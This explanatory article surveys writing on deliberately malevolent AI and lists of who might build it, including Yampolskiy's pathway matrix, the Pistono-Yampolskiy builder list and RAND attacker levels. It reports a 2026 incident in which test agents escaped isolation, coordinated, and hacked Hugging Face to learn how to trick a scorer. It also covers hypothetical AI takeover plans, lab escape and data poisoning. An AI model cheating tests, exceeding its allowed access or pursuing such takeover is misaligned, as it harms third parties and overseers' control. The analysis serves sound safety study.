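# Deliberately malevolent AI and the lists of who might build it

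## What counts as a deliberately malevolent AI

A deliberately malevolent AI is an artificial intelligence system that someone designs, or later changes, to do harm. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious damage and how people might prevent it. Most work in that field concerns accidents, in which a company builds a system for a good purpose but makes a mistake, and the system does harm that nobody wanted. Writers on malevolent AI instead consider people or organisations that want to cause harm. They usually cite the computer virus as a precedent, because its author means it to do damage.

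Two short papers set out the idea. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous and argued that intentional design was the most worrying. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, released the paper in November 2015 and presented it at a workshop on AI, ethics and society the following February. That May, in *Unethical Research*, Federico Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) examined intentional design by itself.

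Pistono, an independent researcher, and Yampolskiy gave their paper the subtitle "How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence". They modelled it on computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defences so that defenders know what to expect. They wrote that hundreds of papers proposed ways to make a safe machine, but that they knew of none on how someone would make a malevolent artificial intelligence, which they abbreviate to MAI. The paper gives few instructions because they deliberately left out any design detail that would help a wrongdoer, was not already obvious and had no quick fix. It lists who might try to build an MAI, including militaries, corporations, criminals and doomsday cults, and discusses how closed source code and the lack of an oversight board would help them. It also describes what the finished system might do to economies, governments, legislatures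 and armies.

The safety literature they were answering focused on getting the design right. It dealt with bugs, objectives with the wrong weights, systems that misread an instruction because they lack human common sense, and systems that resist correction once somebody notices the fault. The field calls the underlying task alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its maker intends. Misalignment means that the system pursues goals its maker did not intend. Yampolskiy also set aside the scenario familiar from films, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, because he thought it was probably the least likely route to a dangerous AI.

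### The borrowed vocabulary

Yampolskiy started from malware. In a 2012 paper, he used the name "hazardous software" for programs that people write to do harm, such as viruses, spyware, Trojan horses and worms. He called such a program "hazardous intelligent software" if it had real intelligence, and he thought it would then carry risks that ordinary malware does not. The writer's purpose distinguishes this kind of software from other software. Yampolskiy reprinted the passage in 2015 and again with Pistono in 2016.

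The term "artificial intelligence hazard", which he and Pistono took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is defined without reference to purpose. Bostrom meant computer-related risks in which the threat comes mainly from the program's "cognitive sophistication" rather than from the actuators it starts with. An actuator is anything that lets a program act on the world, such as a motor, a valve or a gun. A program that starts with only a text window qualifies if it is clever enough to gain other actuators by persuading people or hacking. A missile with a crude guidance chip does not qualify, because the danger comes from its warhead.

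Pistono and Yampolskiy also define "unfriendly AI" by inverting AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of "friendly AI". They use the term for a superhuman artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could take on any kind of problem) whose effect on humanity is negative. They add that the system need not be hostile and can simply be neutral to our needs, as a developer who drains a marsh is neutral to the frogs.

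The last idea that Pistono and Yampolskiy borrow is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, also from 2012. They state it as the claim that an AI system can have any combination of intelligence and goals; in more careful versions, it is almost any combination. Intelligence here means skill at finding means, and a goal is the end that the means serve. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, a system's position on one would not determine its position on the other, so great intelligence can go with a cruel or pointless goal.

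If the thesis holds, people cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to recognize wicked orders and refuse them. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely it is. It gives equal support to people who fear accidents, since high intelligence is as compatible with a goal introduced by a programming error as with one a cult chose deliberately. For a malevolent AI to exist, somebody has to supply the bad goal. According to Pistono and Yampolskiy, this can happen in the initial design or later, when a customer adds the goal to an off-the-shelf superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

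### The matrix of 2015

In 2015, Yampolskiy classified the pathways by which an AI system becomes dangerous, separately from what such a system then does. He sorted them by cause and by whether they occur before or after deployment (when someone releases a system or puts it to work). Three of the causes are external to the system: deliberate acts, mistakes and the surroundings. The fourth is internal, when a system modifies itself. Combining the four causes with the two timings gives eight categories, which he lettered a to h.

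| When the system became dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | **a.** Weapons, sabotage, tools for crime, bad training data | **c.** Bugs, badly weighted objectives, or goals out of line with human values | **e.** A complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from extraterrestrials | **g.** A "seed" AI that improves itself and acquires goals of its own on the way |
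| After deployment | **b.** Hacking, lies, harmful orders, release from a laboratory | **d.** Flaws that surface only in use, such as a misheard or careless command | **f.** A hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray that flips a single bit | **h.** A system already beyond human ability that sheds its safeguards, or had only feigned being benign |

He noted that problems can arise at both stages, and he put each one in the cell where he thought it most likely to occur.

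Yampolskiy begins cell a with weapons. He says, without giving a source, that militaries fund a majority of AI researchers, and concludes that the main types of purposely dangerous AI are robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. In 2015 a human still approved each decision to kill, but he considers this a logistical limit that an army could lift at any time. He points to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval.

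The same cell includes sabotage of well-intentioned projects. Anyone with access could do this, including a programmer, a tester or "even janitor". Outsiders could break into an unfinished project and alter or steal the code. Someone could also corrupt the training data, the examples from which a system learns, without touching the code, so that the system learns the wrong things. The cell also includes crime by proxy, where a person builds software to break the law so that he can avoid blame. Yampolskiy cites a January 2015 news story about a bot that bought drugs and a fake passport, and he also lists illegal markets, insider trading and tax fraud. He expects that people could automate practically every crime as systems improve.

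In cell b, the developers build the system correctly, but someone may later feed it false information or order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expected this to become easy once companies sold AI with a "just add goals" architecture, in which the buyer supplies the goals for a generally competent system. Hackers could rewrite a system's objective or take over a military robot. They could also infect a system with an ordinary computer virus or with what he calls a cognitive virus, an idea that influences the system as a cult's teaching influences a recruit. He also considers blackmail, in which a criminal threatens a system that has a drive to preserve itself, or threatens somebody it is attached to.

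These cases mix two roles. A maker gives a system its goals or dispositions, and a user directs a system that already exists. The hacker who rewrites an existing system's objective becomes a maker. The person who types a criminal order into an unaltered system is a user and, strictly speaking, has not produced a malevolent AI, because neither the system's design nor any later change to it is harmful. Yampolskiy counts this case anyway, so his "on purpose" column is broader than the definition. "Just add goals" software would be a borderline case, since the customer supplies the goals that a maker normally would.

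Similarly, some systems are purpose-built for harm, like a cyber weapon. Others are repurposed, meaning that somebody made them for ordinary uses and somebody else adapted them to do harm. Repurposing can happen even before release, as when a saboteur turns an honest project to harm.

### Intention, goals and effects

Malevolence ordinarily means a person's wish to do harm. Applied to an AI system, the word can describe the intentions of whoever made it, the system's own goals, or its effects. Any of these can occur without the others. A virus writer intends damage, but a simple virus has essentially no goals. A well-meaning programmer can give a system a disastrous goal through a typing error. A system with unobjectionable goals can still cause harm while pursuing them.

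Yampolskiy was loose about what counts as malevolent from the beginning. In 2015 he announced a survey of the pathways to "malicious" AI, but six of the eight cells in his table require no malice from anyone. Under mistakes, he lists a plan to copy a human brain into a computer as the basis for a friendly AI. The planners mean well, but he calls the likely result malevolent because it would have human vices on a larger scale.

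The shift in meaning matters more in *Unethical Research* because it is part of the argument. Pistono and Yampolskiy begin by setting aside unintentional problems to focus on "intentional malice in design". Within a page they define unfriendly AI by its effects, so that an indifferent system can qualify, and write that a system can "become malevolent" without its designer intending it. They then list who might want an MAI, naming only people and human organisations. The advice that follows on how to create one includes mistakes that "ill-informed but not purposefully malevolent" designers are likely to make, such as connecting an untested system to the internet.

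By the middle of the paper, the MAI's builders are mostly absent and nobody gives it orders. It rents its services to companies that want cheap labour, and uses the access to take over their servers. It runs a network of firms that look normal from outside, whose employees do not know what they work for. It stages coups, sets governments against one another and lobbies the US Congress because lobbying costs less than the alternatives. It avoids open warfare for as long as it can, since armies are hard to hide and it is better off unnoticed. The builders reappear only in the conclusion, where Pistono and Yampolskiy write that the damage depends on whose bidding the system is doing.

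The existence of human villains is evidence that somebody might build a harmful AI, but not that the AI would plot on its own account, which needs a separate argument. Some builder, perhaps a doomsday cult, might give a system the goal of seizing power and then give up control of it, and everything in the middle of Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper could follow. But they do not say this, and it would fit few of the others on their list. A corporation that wants a monopoly gains nothing from a machine that takes the market for itself.

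The definition should therefore keep intention, which is what "deliberately" refers to. A system whose goals depart from what its maker intended is already called misaligned, and harm that nobody intended is already called an accident. The "someone" in the definition need not be the original maker, so it includes saboteurs and hackers.

### Hard cases

A military drone that kills the people its operators order it to kill is doing the harm its makers intended. On a plain reading, that makes it a malevolent AI, and Yampolskiy puts drones in cell a. Many people would hesitate to call a drone malevolent if it defends a country against invasion. Yampolskiy wrote that telling a malevolent AI from a merely better weapon "becomes an important problem in AI safety research", but he did not take the question further.

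A wide reading of harm fits Yampolskiy's examples, which run down to tax fraud, better than one limited to harm to humanity as a whole, which would also exclude the drones and most of the criminals. On the wide reading, though, "malevolent" means only that injury is intended, whether or not it is justified. This reading also includes ordinary armed drones, which are dangerous because of the missiles they carry and so fail Bostrom's test for an artificial intelligence hazard. Fears about superior intelligence therefore apply least to the systems that most clearly belong in cell a today.

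Yampolskiy uses the cancer case to illustrate a hack. Many AI systems work by raising a score, which he calls a fitness function. Suppose a medical system has the score *S* = −*N*, where *N* is the number of cancer cases, so fewer cases mean a higher score. If a hacker deletes the minus sign, the score becomes *S* = *N*, and the system uses the same medical knowledge and planning ability to cause as much cancer as possible. The hacker is to blame, not the original maker, and the system belongs in cell b (repurposed) because a later change made it malevolent.

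A tired programmer could have dropped the same minus sign (cell c), or a cosmic ray could in principle have flipped the bit that stores it (cell f). In all three histories, the program is identical and does the same thing to patients. An engineer who had only the program could not tell whether it was malevolent under the definition, because that depends on what some person did and why.

Yampolskiy also imagines two systems, one that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law and one that the West builds to enforce liberal democracy. Both do exactly what their makers designed them to do, and each side may consider the other's system malevolent. He classifies both as mistakes, which is odd because by his own account nobody has made one. A more reliable test of malevolence is whether the maker intends injury, coercion or loss to particular people, regardless of whether he thinks his aim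 is good. Requiring makers to believe their own aims are bad would exclude almost everyone, since even members of a doomsday cult may well believe they are doing right. Relying on outsiders' disapproval would include every system that has opponents. Under the intent test, whether either system is malevolent depends on what "enforce" involves. A program that registers voters is not malevolent, but one built to pick out dissenters for prison or flogging is, whichever side builds it and however sincere the builder.

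Suppose researchers train a model to be harmful so that they can study it in a sealed laboratory. They want the model to have a harmful disposition, but they do not intend it to harm anyone. The model still counts as deliberately malevolent, just as smallpox in a secure freezer is still smallpox, but its makers do not belong in the same group as cults and criminals. Yampolskiy describes a similar case in cell b, an unsafe system that its keepers never meant to deploy. Hackers might help it escape for their own reasons, and so might machine-rights campaigners who believe that all intelligent beings should be free. A malevolent AI could then reach the world without anyone involved wanting it to cause damage.

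The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke in during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, chiefly an internal research model that it did not plan to release, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden answer, the "flag". The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

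The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got round both restrictions and shared discoveries on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. They had a general method of cheating within four hours. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. They had reasoned that the scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating.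 OpenAI's version did not check for this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents caused harm by running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining some private data. They were trying to cheat on a test, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI wanted models that could hack inside the test, and it chose to weaken the safeguards. But neither account suggests that anyone wanted Hugging Face attacked, and OpenAI describes the episode as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were therefore misaligned but not malevolent, because intending to build something capable of harm is different from intending it to do harm.

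OpenAI has an interest in that verdict. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour and excluded the adequacy of the safeguards. Still, commentators with no stake in the company read the behaviour in much the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task by unintended means. The behaviour best fits cell c of Yampolskiy's matrix, because OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run behind the main model, and that training had reinforced it. Part of it belongs to cell h, where Yampolskiy warned that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe.

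Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this way of talking in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour overlook the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made, and may end up building the company's defence for it. The warning is fair, but it concerns responsibility, which is broader than malevolence. People who meant no harm may still have been careless. California alleges something like carelessness in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the escape on inadequate testing and safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested the claim. If Bonta proves it, OpenAI will have been negligent with a dangerous system,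 but the incident will still count as an accident.

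## Who appears on the lists of possible builders

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy named eleven kinds of people they worried might deliberately build a malevolent AI. They offered these as representative examples and called the list "very far from being comprehensive". The attack on Hugging Face differs from the cases they worried about, because nobody seems to have wanted it.

### The eleven entries

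Each entry names an actor and says what that actor wants. This report adds the last column of the table, which gives the kind of AI system that would satisfy the motive. A powerful and obedient system carries out any instructions its owner gives, and an honest owner would want the same kind of system. A harmful system has the damage built into its design or goals.

| Entry | Stated motive | What the motive calls for |
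|---|---|---|
| Military | Dominance, through cyber-weapons and robot soldiers | Harmful and obedient: a weapon has to injure, but only on command |
| Governments | Hegemony, control of people, the fall of other governments | Powerful and obedient |
| Corporations | Monopoly, by destroying competitors illegally | Powerful and obedient |
| Villains | Taking over the world, with AI as "a dominance tool" | Powerful and obedient |
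| Black hats (malicious hackers) | Stealing information or resources, or destroying computer infrastructure | Obedient for theft; harmful and obedient for sabotage |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world "by any means" | Harmful; obedience is optional |
| The depressed | Suicide by AI | A system that will kill its user, with no need to harm anyone else |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books "in any way possible" | Neither in particular; anything spectacular would do |
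| Criminals | Avoiding risk and responsibility by acting through a proxy | Obedient, and hard to trace to its owner |
| AI risk deniers | Showing that AI is not a risk, and so ignoring caution | A harmless system; any damage would be an accident |
| AI safety researchers, if unethical | Justifying their funding and securing their jobs | Harmful enough to alarm people, preferably still under control |

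Most of these actors want an AI that obeys them. For governments, corporations, villains and criminals, the harm would come from their instructions, so they may never need to build anything. A government that wants to track its critics could license a general-purpose system for the job, making it a user. It would become a maker only if the system refused and government engineers retrained it to comply. An army is different because a robot soldier is built as a weapon, but the army would still want it to follow orders.

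Of the eleven possible builders on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list, only a cult that wants to kill everyone could be content with a machine that nobody controls. Risk deniers, by contrast, skip the precautions because they expect their system to be safe, so they do not fit the list's heading, the "purposeful creation" of malevolent AI.

Yampolskiy soon shortened the list to nine entries in *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. He drops the villains and the depressed, and renames "black hats" "hackers". He gives no reason for the cuts. He now describes the risk deniers as trying to support their argument but making errors that undermine it, so he more or less concedes that their entry is about mistakes. He also writes that the research makes it possible to "profile potential perpetrators", which is a large claim given that the list has only one clause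 about each.

A year later, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a paper by nine philosophers and engineers including Yampolskiy, repeated all eleven entries almost word for word and added no evidence for any of them. The paper does give a real example of people corrupting a finished system, a route that Yampolskiy's matrix already covered. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later because internet users had taught it to make offensive remarks. No entry on the list fits those users. They were not after money, power or the end of the world, as far as anyone can tell, and they needed no technical skill.

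### Catalogues that cover every technology

Pistono and Yampolskiy's list covers only AI. In the same year, the philosopher Émile Torres catalogued the agents who might cause an existential catastrophe with any technology, including nuclear weapons, engineered germs and self-copying microscopic robots. An existential catastrophe either kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently and severely worse off.

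Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, begins by complaining that scholars had carefully sorted the dangerous technologies but had only vague phrases for the people who might use them. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), a longer paper that followed in August, defines a tool as any technology that an agent could use for its ends, and an agent as anything able to choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. A tool becomes dangerous only when an agent is there to use it, whether on purpose or by mistake. Torres calls this pairing the "agent-tool coupling" and its human or machine half "agential risk".

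*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, uses a version of a two-world thought experiment to make the case for studying agents. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy everything, and nearly every citizen can get them. World B has one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can get. World B looks safer judging by weapons and access alone, but its inhabitants are psychopaths, while World A's are peaceniks.

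The example works partly because everyone in each world is alike. In a mixed population, where a few would-be destroyers live among many peaceable people, wide access matters much more because it determines whether the weapon reaches those few. The example does show that the number of weapons is not a measure of danger, but it doesn't show how much of the danger in the real world comes from access to weapons and how much from people's intent to use them.

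Torres's other main distinction is between terror, where an agent intends the catastrophe, and error, where the agent causes it by accident. Suppose that 500 people out of ten billion have a button that would destroy civilisation, and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, even though nobody intends harm. This result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If each person's chance were one in ten thousand, the result would be about 5%.

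Torres argues that anyone who wants human extinction must be both suicidal, in that he doesn't value his own survival afterwards, and omnicidal, in that he wants everyone else dead too. This excludes most states and most political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it, or at least want their own group to do so. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a cause that he expects to outlive him. Someone who wants what Torres calls stagnation, a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny, need not meet both conditions, because he might hope to survive it.

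The August paper names five types of agent: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors (such as school shooters with a grudge against the world), ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. In December Torres added negative utilitarians, who believe that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. R. N. Smart, a Scottish philosopher, pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since people who do not exist cannot suffer.

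Torres lists superintelligence as an agent, reasoning that a machine with at least human-level intelligence would make its own decisions. Pistono and Yampolskiy's main subject is the people who would deliberately program such a machine to be hostile, but Torres mentions them only in a single parenthesis. Torres counts them as agential risks too, but indirect ones, because the machine would do the destroying. Other agents could use less capable AI systems as ordinary tools. A malevolent AI can therefore be either an agent or a tool, depending on how much it decides for itself.

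Torres also matches agents to tools, which Pistono and Yampolskiy do not do. A negative utilitarian would look for something likely to kill everyone, since a weapon that left survivors might increase suffering. Torres thinks self-replicating nanobots would suit this agent best. Ted Kaczynski, the American who carried out a bombing campaign against technological society, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to go extinct, so someone like him might prefer a germ or a nuclear weapon.

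The same exercise reveals a gap in the 2016 list. Pistono and Yampolskiy show that various people might find a malevolent AI useful, but not that they would choose one over the alternatives. Their paper names an engineered virus or bacterium as one of the easiest ways for a finished malevolent AI to exterminate humanity, so a cult might reasonably skip the AI and make the pathogen itself. The best reply is that the cult doesn't know how to make the pathogen and would want the AI to work it out, but that is an argument about ability, and the list covers only motives.

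Alexey Turchin, who draws diagrams of catastrophic risks, answered Torres with *The map of agents which may create x-risks* (x-risks are existential risks). He added superpowers, because they had created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, because they were leading the work on artificial general intelligence. He also added blackmailers who might build a doomsday weapon to extract concessions, perhaps for a good cause. His map even includes people who work on preventing existential risks, since they could overlook an obvious danger or give terrorists ideas.

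Turchin's colours sort the agents by whether they exist, whether they are willing, and whether they have the means:

- Red agents exist and already have the technology to destroy humanity. His examples are superpowers and "arrogant scientists".
- Yellow agents exist and want to end the world but lack the technology, like the Islamic State.
- Green agents do not exist, but someone could coherently hold their values, as with the doomsday blackmailer.
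- Blue agents will become dangerous only when much more powerful technology arrives. He mentions AI hackers and children with biology kits.

Many agents fit none of the four and stay white. Some placements are also doubtful. Turchin colours the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement yellow, although Torres had pointed out that it rejects violence and coercion. Still, unlike the 2016 list, the colours distinguish between wanting to end the world and having the means to do it. A superpower has the means but, according to Torres, no wish to end the world, while an apocalyptic sect may want to end it but be unable to.

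Turchin and Torres disagree about how much motives matter. Turchin expects dangerous technology to spread from superpowers to ever smaller groups, until millions of people have laboratories at home. At that point, he writes, only the number of agents will matter, not their exact motivations. He is probably right about accidents, as the calculation with 500 buttons suggests. But motive still matters for deliberate destruction, however cheap the technology becomes, because one member of a destructive sect may add far more risk than a million contented hobbyists.

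Turchin's map, like Torres's catalogue, covers every existential risk. Terrorism researchers do write about AI specifically, but they have mostly asked other questions. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, lists three: how violent groups misuse AI now, how their misuse may change, and how AI can help stop them. All three treat AI as a tool. The article argues that AI also creates the social conditions in which political violence has tended to begin, and draws on work about extremists who oppose technology. If it is right, AI may add members to lists like Torres's, but people who hate technology are not obvious candidates for the 2016 list of possible builders.

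### One doomsday cult, sorted four ways

Nearly all these lists include, under various names, a cult that expects the end of the world and wants to bring it about. How dangerous such a cult looks and how one would respond to it depend on how one classifies it.

Pistono and Yampolskiy sort possible builders by motive, and describe doomsday cults as "attempting to bring the end of the world by any means". This identifies people whom threats may not deter, because they do not want the future that the usual threats would take away. But the description does not explain why a cult wants the world to end. A sect that expects to be saved and a sect that regards life as a misfortune would get the same entry, though a negotiator would have to talk to them quite differently.

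In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorts agents by aim, and treats this as largely independent of motive. For example, a religious fanatic and a radical environmentalist may both want civilisation to end. The four aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. An agent may have more than one aim, but many have a single ultimate goal.

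A doomsday cult could have any of the four, so the label covers groups that would need nearly opposite things from an AI system. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, expected a third world war that its own members would survive. A group with that belief needs a good deal of control over the system, which has to start a war and spare the faithful. A group that wants extinction can do without control. Such a group is much rarer and may not exist, since in 2016 Torres knew of no notable sect that had wanted to destroy everyone including itself.

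In the revision, Torres also considers a question from the researcher Luke Kemp, who calls certain actors "Agents of Doom". Kemp asks who would be most responsible if a catastrophe had happened. Those most responsible may not have wanted it. A company or an army could make a catastrophe more likely through its ordinary work, while a cult that had wanted the world to end for decades might contribute nothing. Torres suggests combining the two approaches.

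Sorting by personality turns attention from the cult to its leader. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use "malevolent" for people, and mean those who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
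- Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's importance with a need for admiration and an obsession with fame or power.
- Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness, boldness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

These traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Many people flatter the boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann focus on people at the extreme end, especially heads of government and chief executives, because a malevolent person without power can do little to affect the long-term future. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

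The AI systems they fear include perfectly obedient ones. In their worst case, a dictator has an AI system that does exactly what he wants and technology that keeps him alive indefinitely, and nobody can ever remove him. They also describe how a malevolent person in charge of an advanced AI project could cause harm less deliberately. Because psychopathy goes with risk-taking, he may ignore warning signs and end up with a system he cannot control. In Torres's terms, this would be an error, although the person who made it would also be capable of terror.

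For the cult, this approach would distinguish a guru who believes his own prophecies from one who mainly enjoys being obeyed. The second has reasons to postpone the end of the world, because he would lose his followers when it came. He might still be the more dangerous one if he were reckless, and his followers could be ordinary people with no dark traits. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that it is difficult to assess the personality of dead leaders, and that historians may notice cruelty more readily in men who did great harm. They consider the evidence "fairly weak" that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism. It would presumably be weaker still for cult leaders, whom they do not study.

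None of this shows whether the cult could do anything. To judge that, one can sort attackers by their resources, as RAND, an American research organisation, did in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND interviewed 32 experts and divided attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, uses the same levels for the theft of technical know-how.

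| Level | Roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
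| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

A rich and well-organised cult would be at OC3, beside the well-resourced terrorists, and a poor one at OC1 or OC2. RAND combined money, skill, staff and access into a single scale and acknowledged that this was a simplification. OC3 is the most mixed level. RAND includes employees of AI companies there, though they may have almost no budget, because they already have access and defending against one costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate. A cult could therefore reach OC3 by raising a million dollars or by converting one senior researcher.

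RAND's levels concern theft, and a thief is not necessarily a builder, but the levels matter here because stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, a cult with a million dollars could not have trained such a model, but it might have stolen one and changed the model's goals. Some developers publish their models' weights, in which case the cult would not need to steal anything.

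The cost of building also falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued and computing were the only cost, a $78 million model would come within a million-dollar budget after a little over six halvings, or about four years. By then the best models would be far ahead of it, so the cult would always be building an outdated model. Whether an outdated model is dangerous enough is a separate question, and the answer changes every year.

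Methods leak too. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought it was feasible even at OC1 to steal know-how in several ways, including through exposed passwords, indiscreet former employees and simple trickery. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because people remember them and talk about them at conferences.

### The 2016 list as a classification

Pistono and Yampolskiy's list works poorly as a classification because its categories overlap. A military is part of a government, and black hats who steal are criminals. A head of state with psychopathic traits who wants to rule the world could be listed under governments, villains or psychopaths, and also under the military if he commands the army.

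The entries overlap because they classify people in different ways. The military and corporations are institutions, while "criminals" are defined by their relation to the law and "AI risk deniers" by an opinion. "Psychopaths" and "the depressed" are supposed to be defined by psychological conditions, and a villain is a character from fiction. The psychological categories are also questionable. Pistono and Yampolskiy describe psychopaths as seeking a place in history, but in the definitions that Althaus and Baumann use, a craving for fame belongs to narcissism. Althaus and Baumann also cite research suggesting that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. If so, many of the psychopaths on the list would also belong to its institutions, and counting both groups would count those people twice.

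Pistono and Yampolskiy's list also surprisingly omits ordinary political terrorists and disgruntled employees. Torres excludes political terrorists from the extinction threat on the grounds that they want their own side to survive, but Pistono and Yampolskiy cannot use that reason because they count much smaller harms. Yampolskiy had also warned about insiders, including janitors, only a few months earlier.

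The entry on depressed people is the worst of the eleven. It reads, in full, "Depressed looking to commit suicide by AI." The phrase seems to echo "suicide by cop", in which a person provokes the police into shooting him. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite no case or research, and do not explain why someone who wished to die would build an advanced AI system to do it. Depression is a common illness, and most people who have it never harm anyone. Even those who are suicidal do not meet Torres's test for wanting human extinction, which requires a wish to kill everyone else as well. Torres worries about people such as school shooters, who want to kill others and then die. Their wish to kill makes them dangerous, and an entry for them would be defensible. But this entry places a large group of patients between doomsday cults and psychopaths, with only a phrase to support it. Yampolskiy was right to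 drop it from the popular version, but unfortunately Charisi and colleagues put it back.

The paper also gives no example to support the accusation that safety researchers might build dangerous systems to protect their jobs.

Pistono and Yampolskiy could fairly reply that they were not attempting a classification. They write that the important thing is "just how prevalent such attempts will be and how numerous such agents can be", and that the agents will vary in competence and success. Their conclusion gives a partly different list, with dictators and "military industrial complexes" in place of hackers and the depressed, so they did not regard the eleven entries as fixed. They also argue there that a wish to control some group of people, or to gain an advantage over somebody, is enough to make a malevolent AI attractive, even to someone who does not want humanity dead.

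The half-page list shows why it is useful to consider many kinds of builder. Anyone who planned for a single type of wrongdoer would miss most of the others, since heavy fines might restrain a corporation but would not deter a cult, and a treaty that binds governments does not bind thieves. Pistono and Yampolskiy's strongest argument on the subject is the one based on the wish for control, because it relies on governments, companies and criminals, whose existence nobody disputes. That argument would be just as strong without the more exotic entries on the list.

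The list does not support the claim that there are large numbers of possible builders, because it counts kinds of builder, not people. Splitting "criminals" into smugglers, fraudsters and extortionists would bring it to thirteen entries without adding a single person. The entries are also unweighted, so the armed forces of every country count as one entry, the same as a lone man who wants to be famous. Estimating the danger from any entry would require knowing how many such people there are, how many of them could get hold of a capable enough system, and how likely each of those is to act.

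## How many such actors there are and what they have done

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a rough estimate of the size of the most extreme group, the "apocalyptic residual", which consists of actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

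Bostrom bases this figure on a general argument rather than a survey. He argues that however immoral or self-defeating an act is, some fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. His paper concerns technology in general, and his main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of individuals in that world would each destroy at least one city, without any conspiracy among them.

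In the real world nuclear bombs are hard to make, so nearly everyone in the residual can do very little. The danger comes from members of the residual who are also what Bostrom calls "empowered actors", people who have the means. There are probably none if only two heads of state have the means, but almost certainly some if millions of people do.

### The arithmetic of many actors

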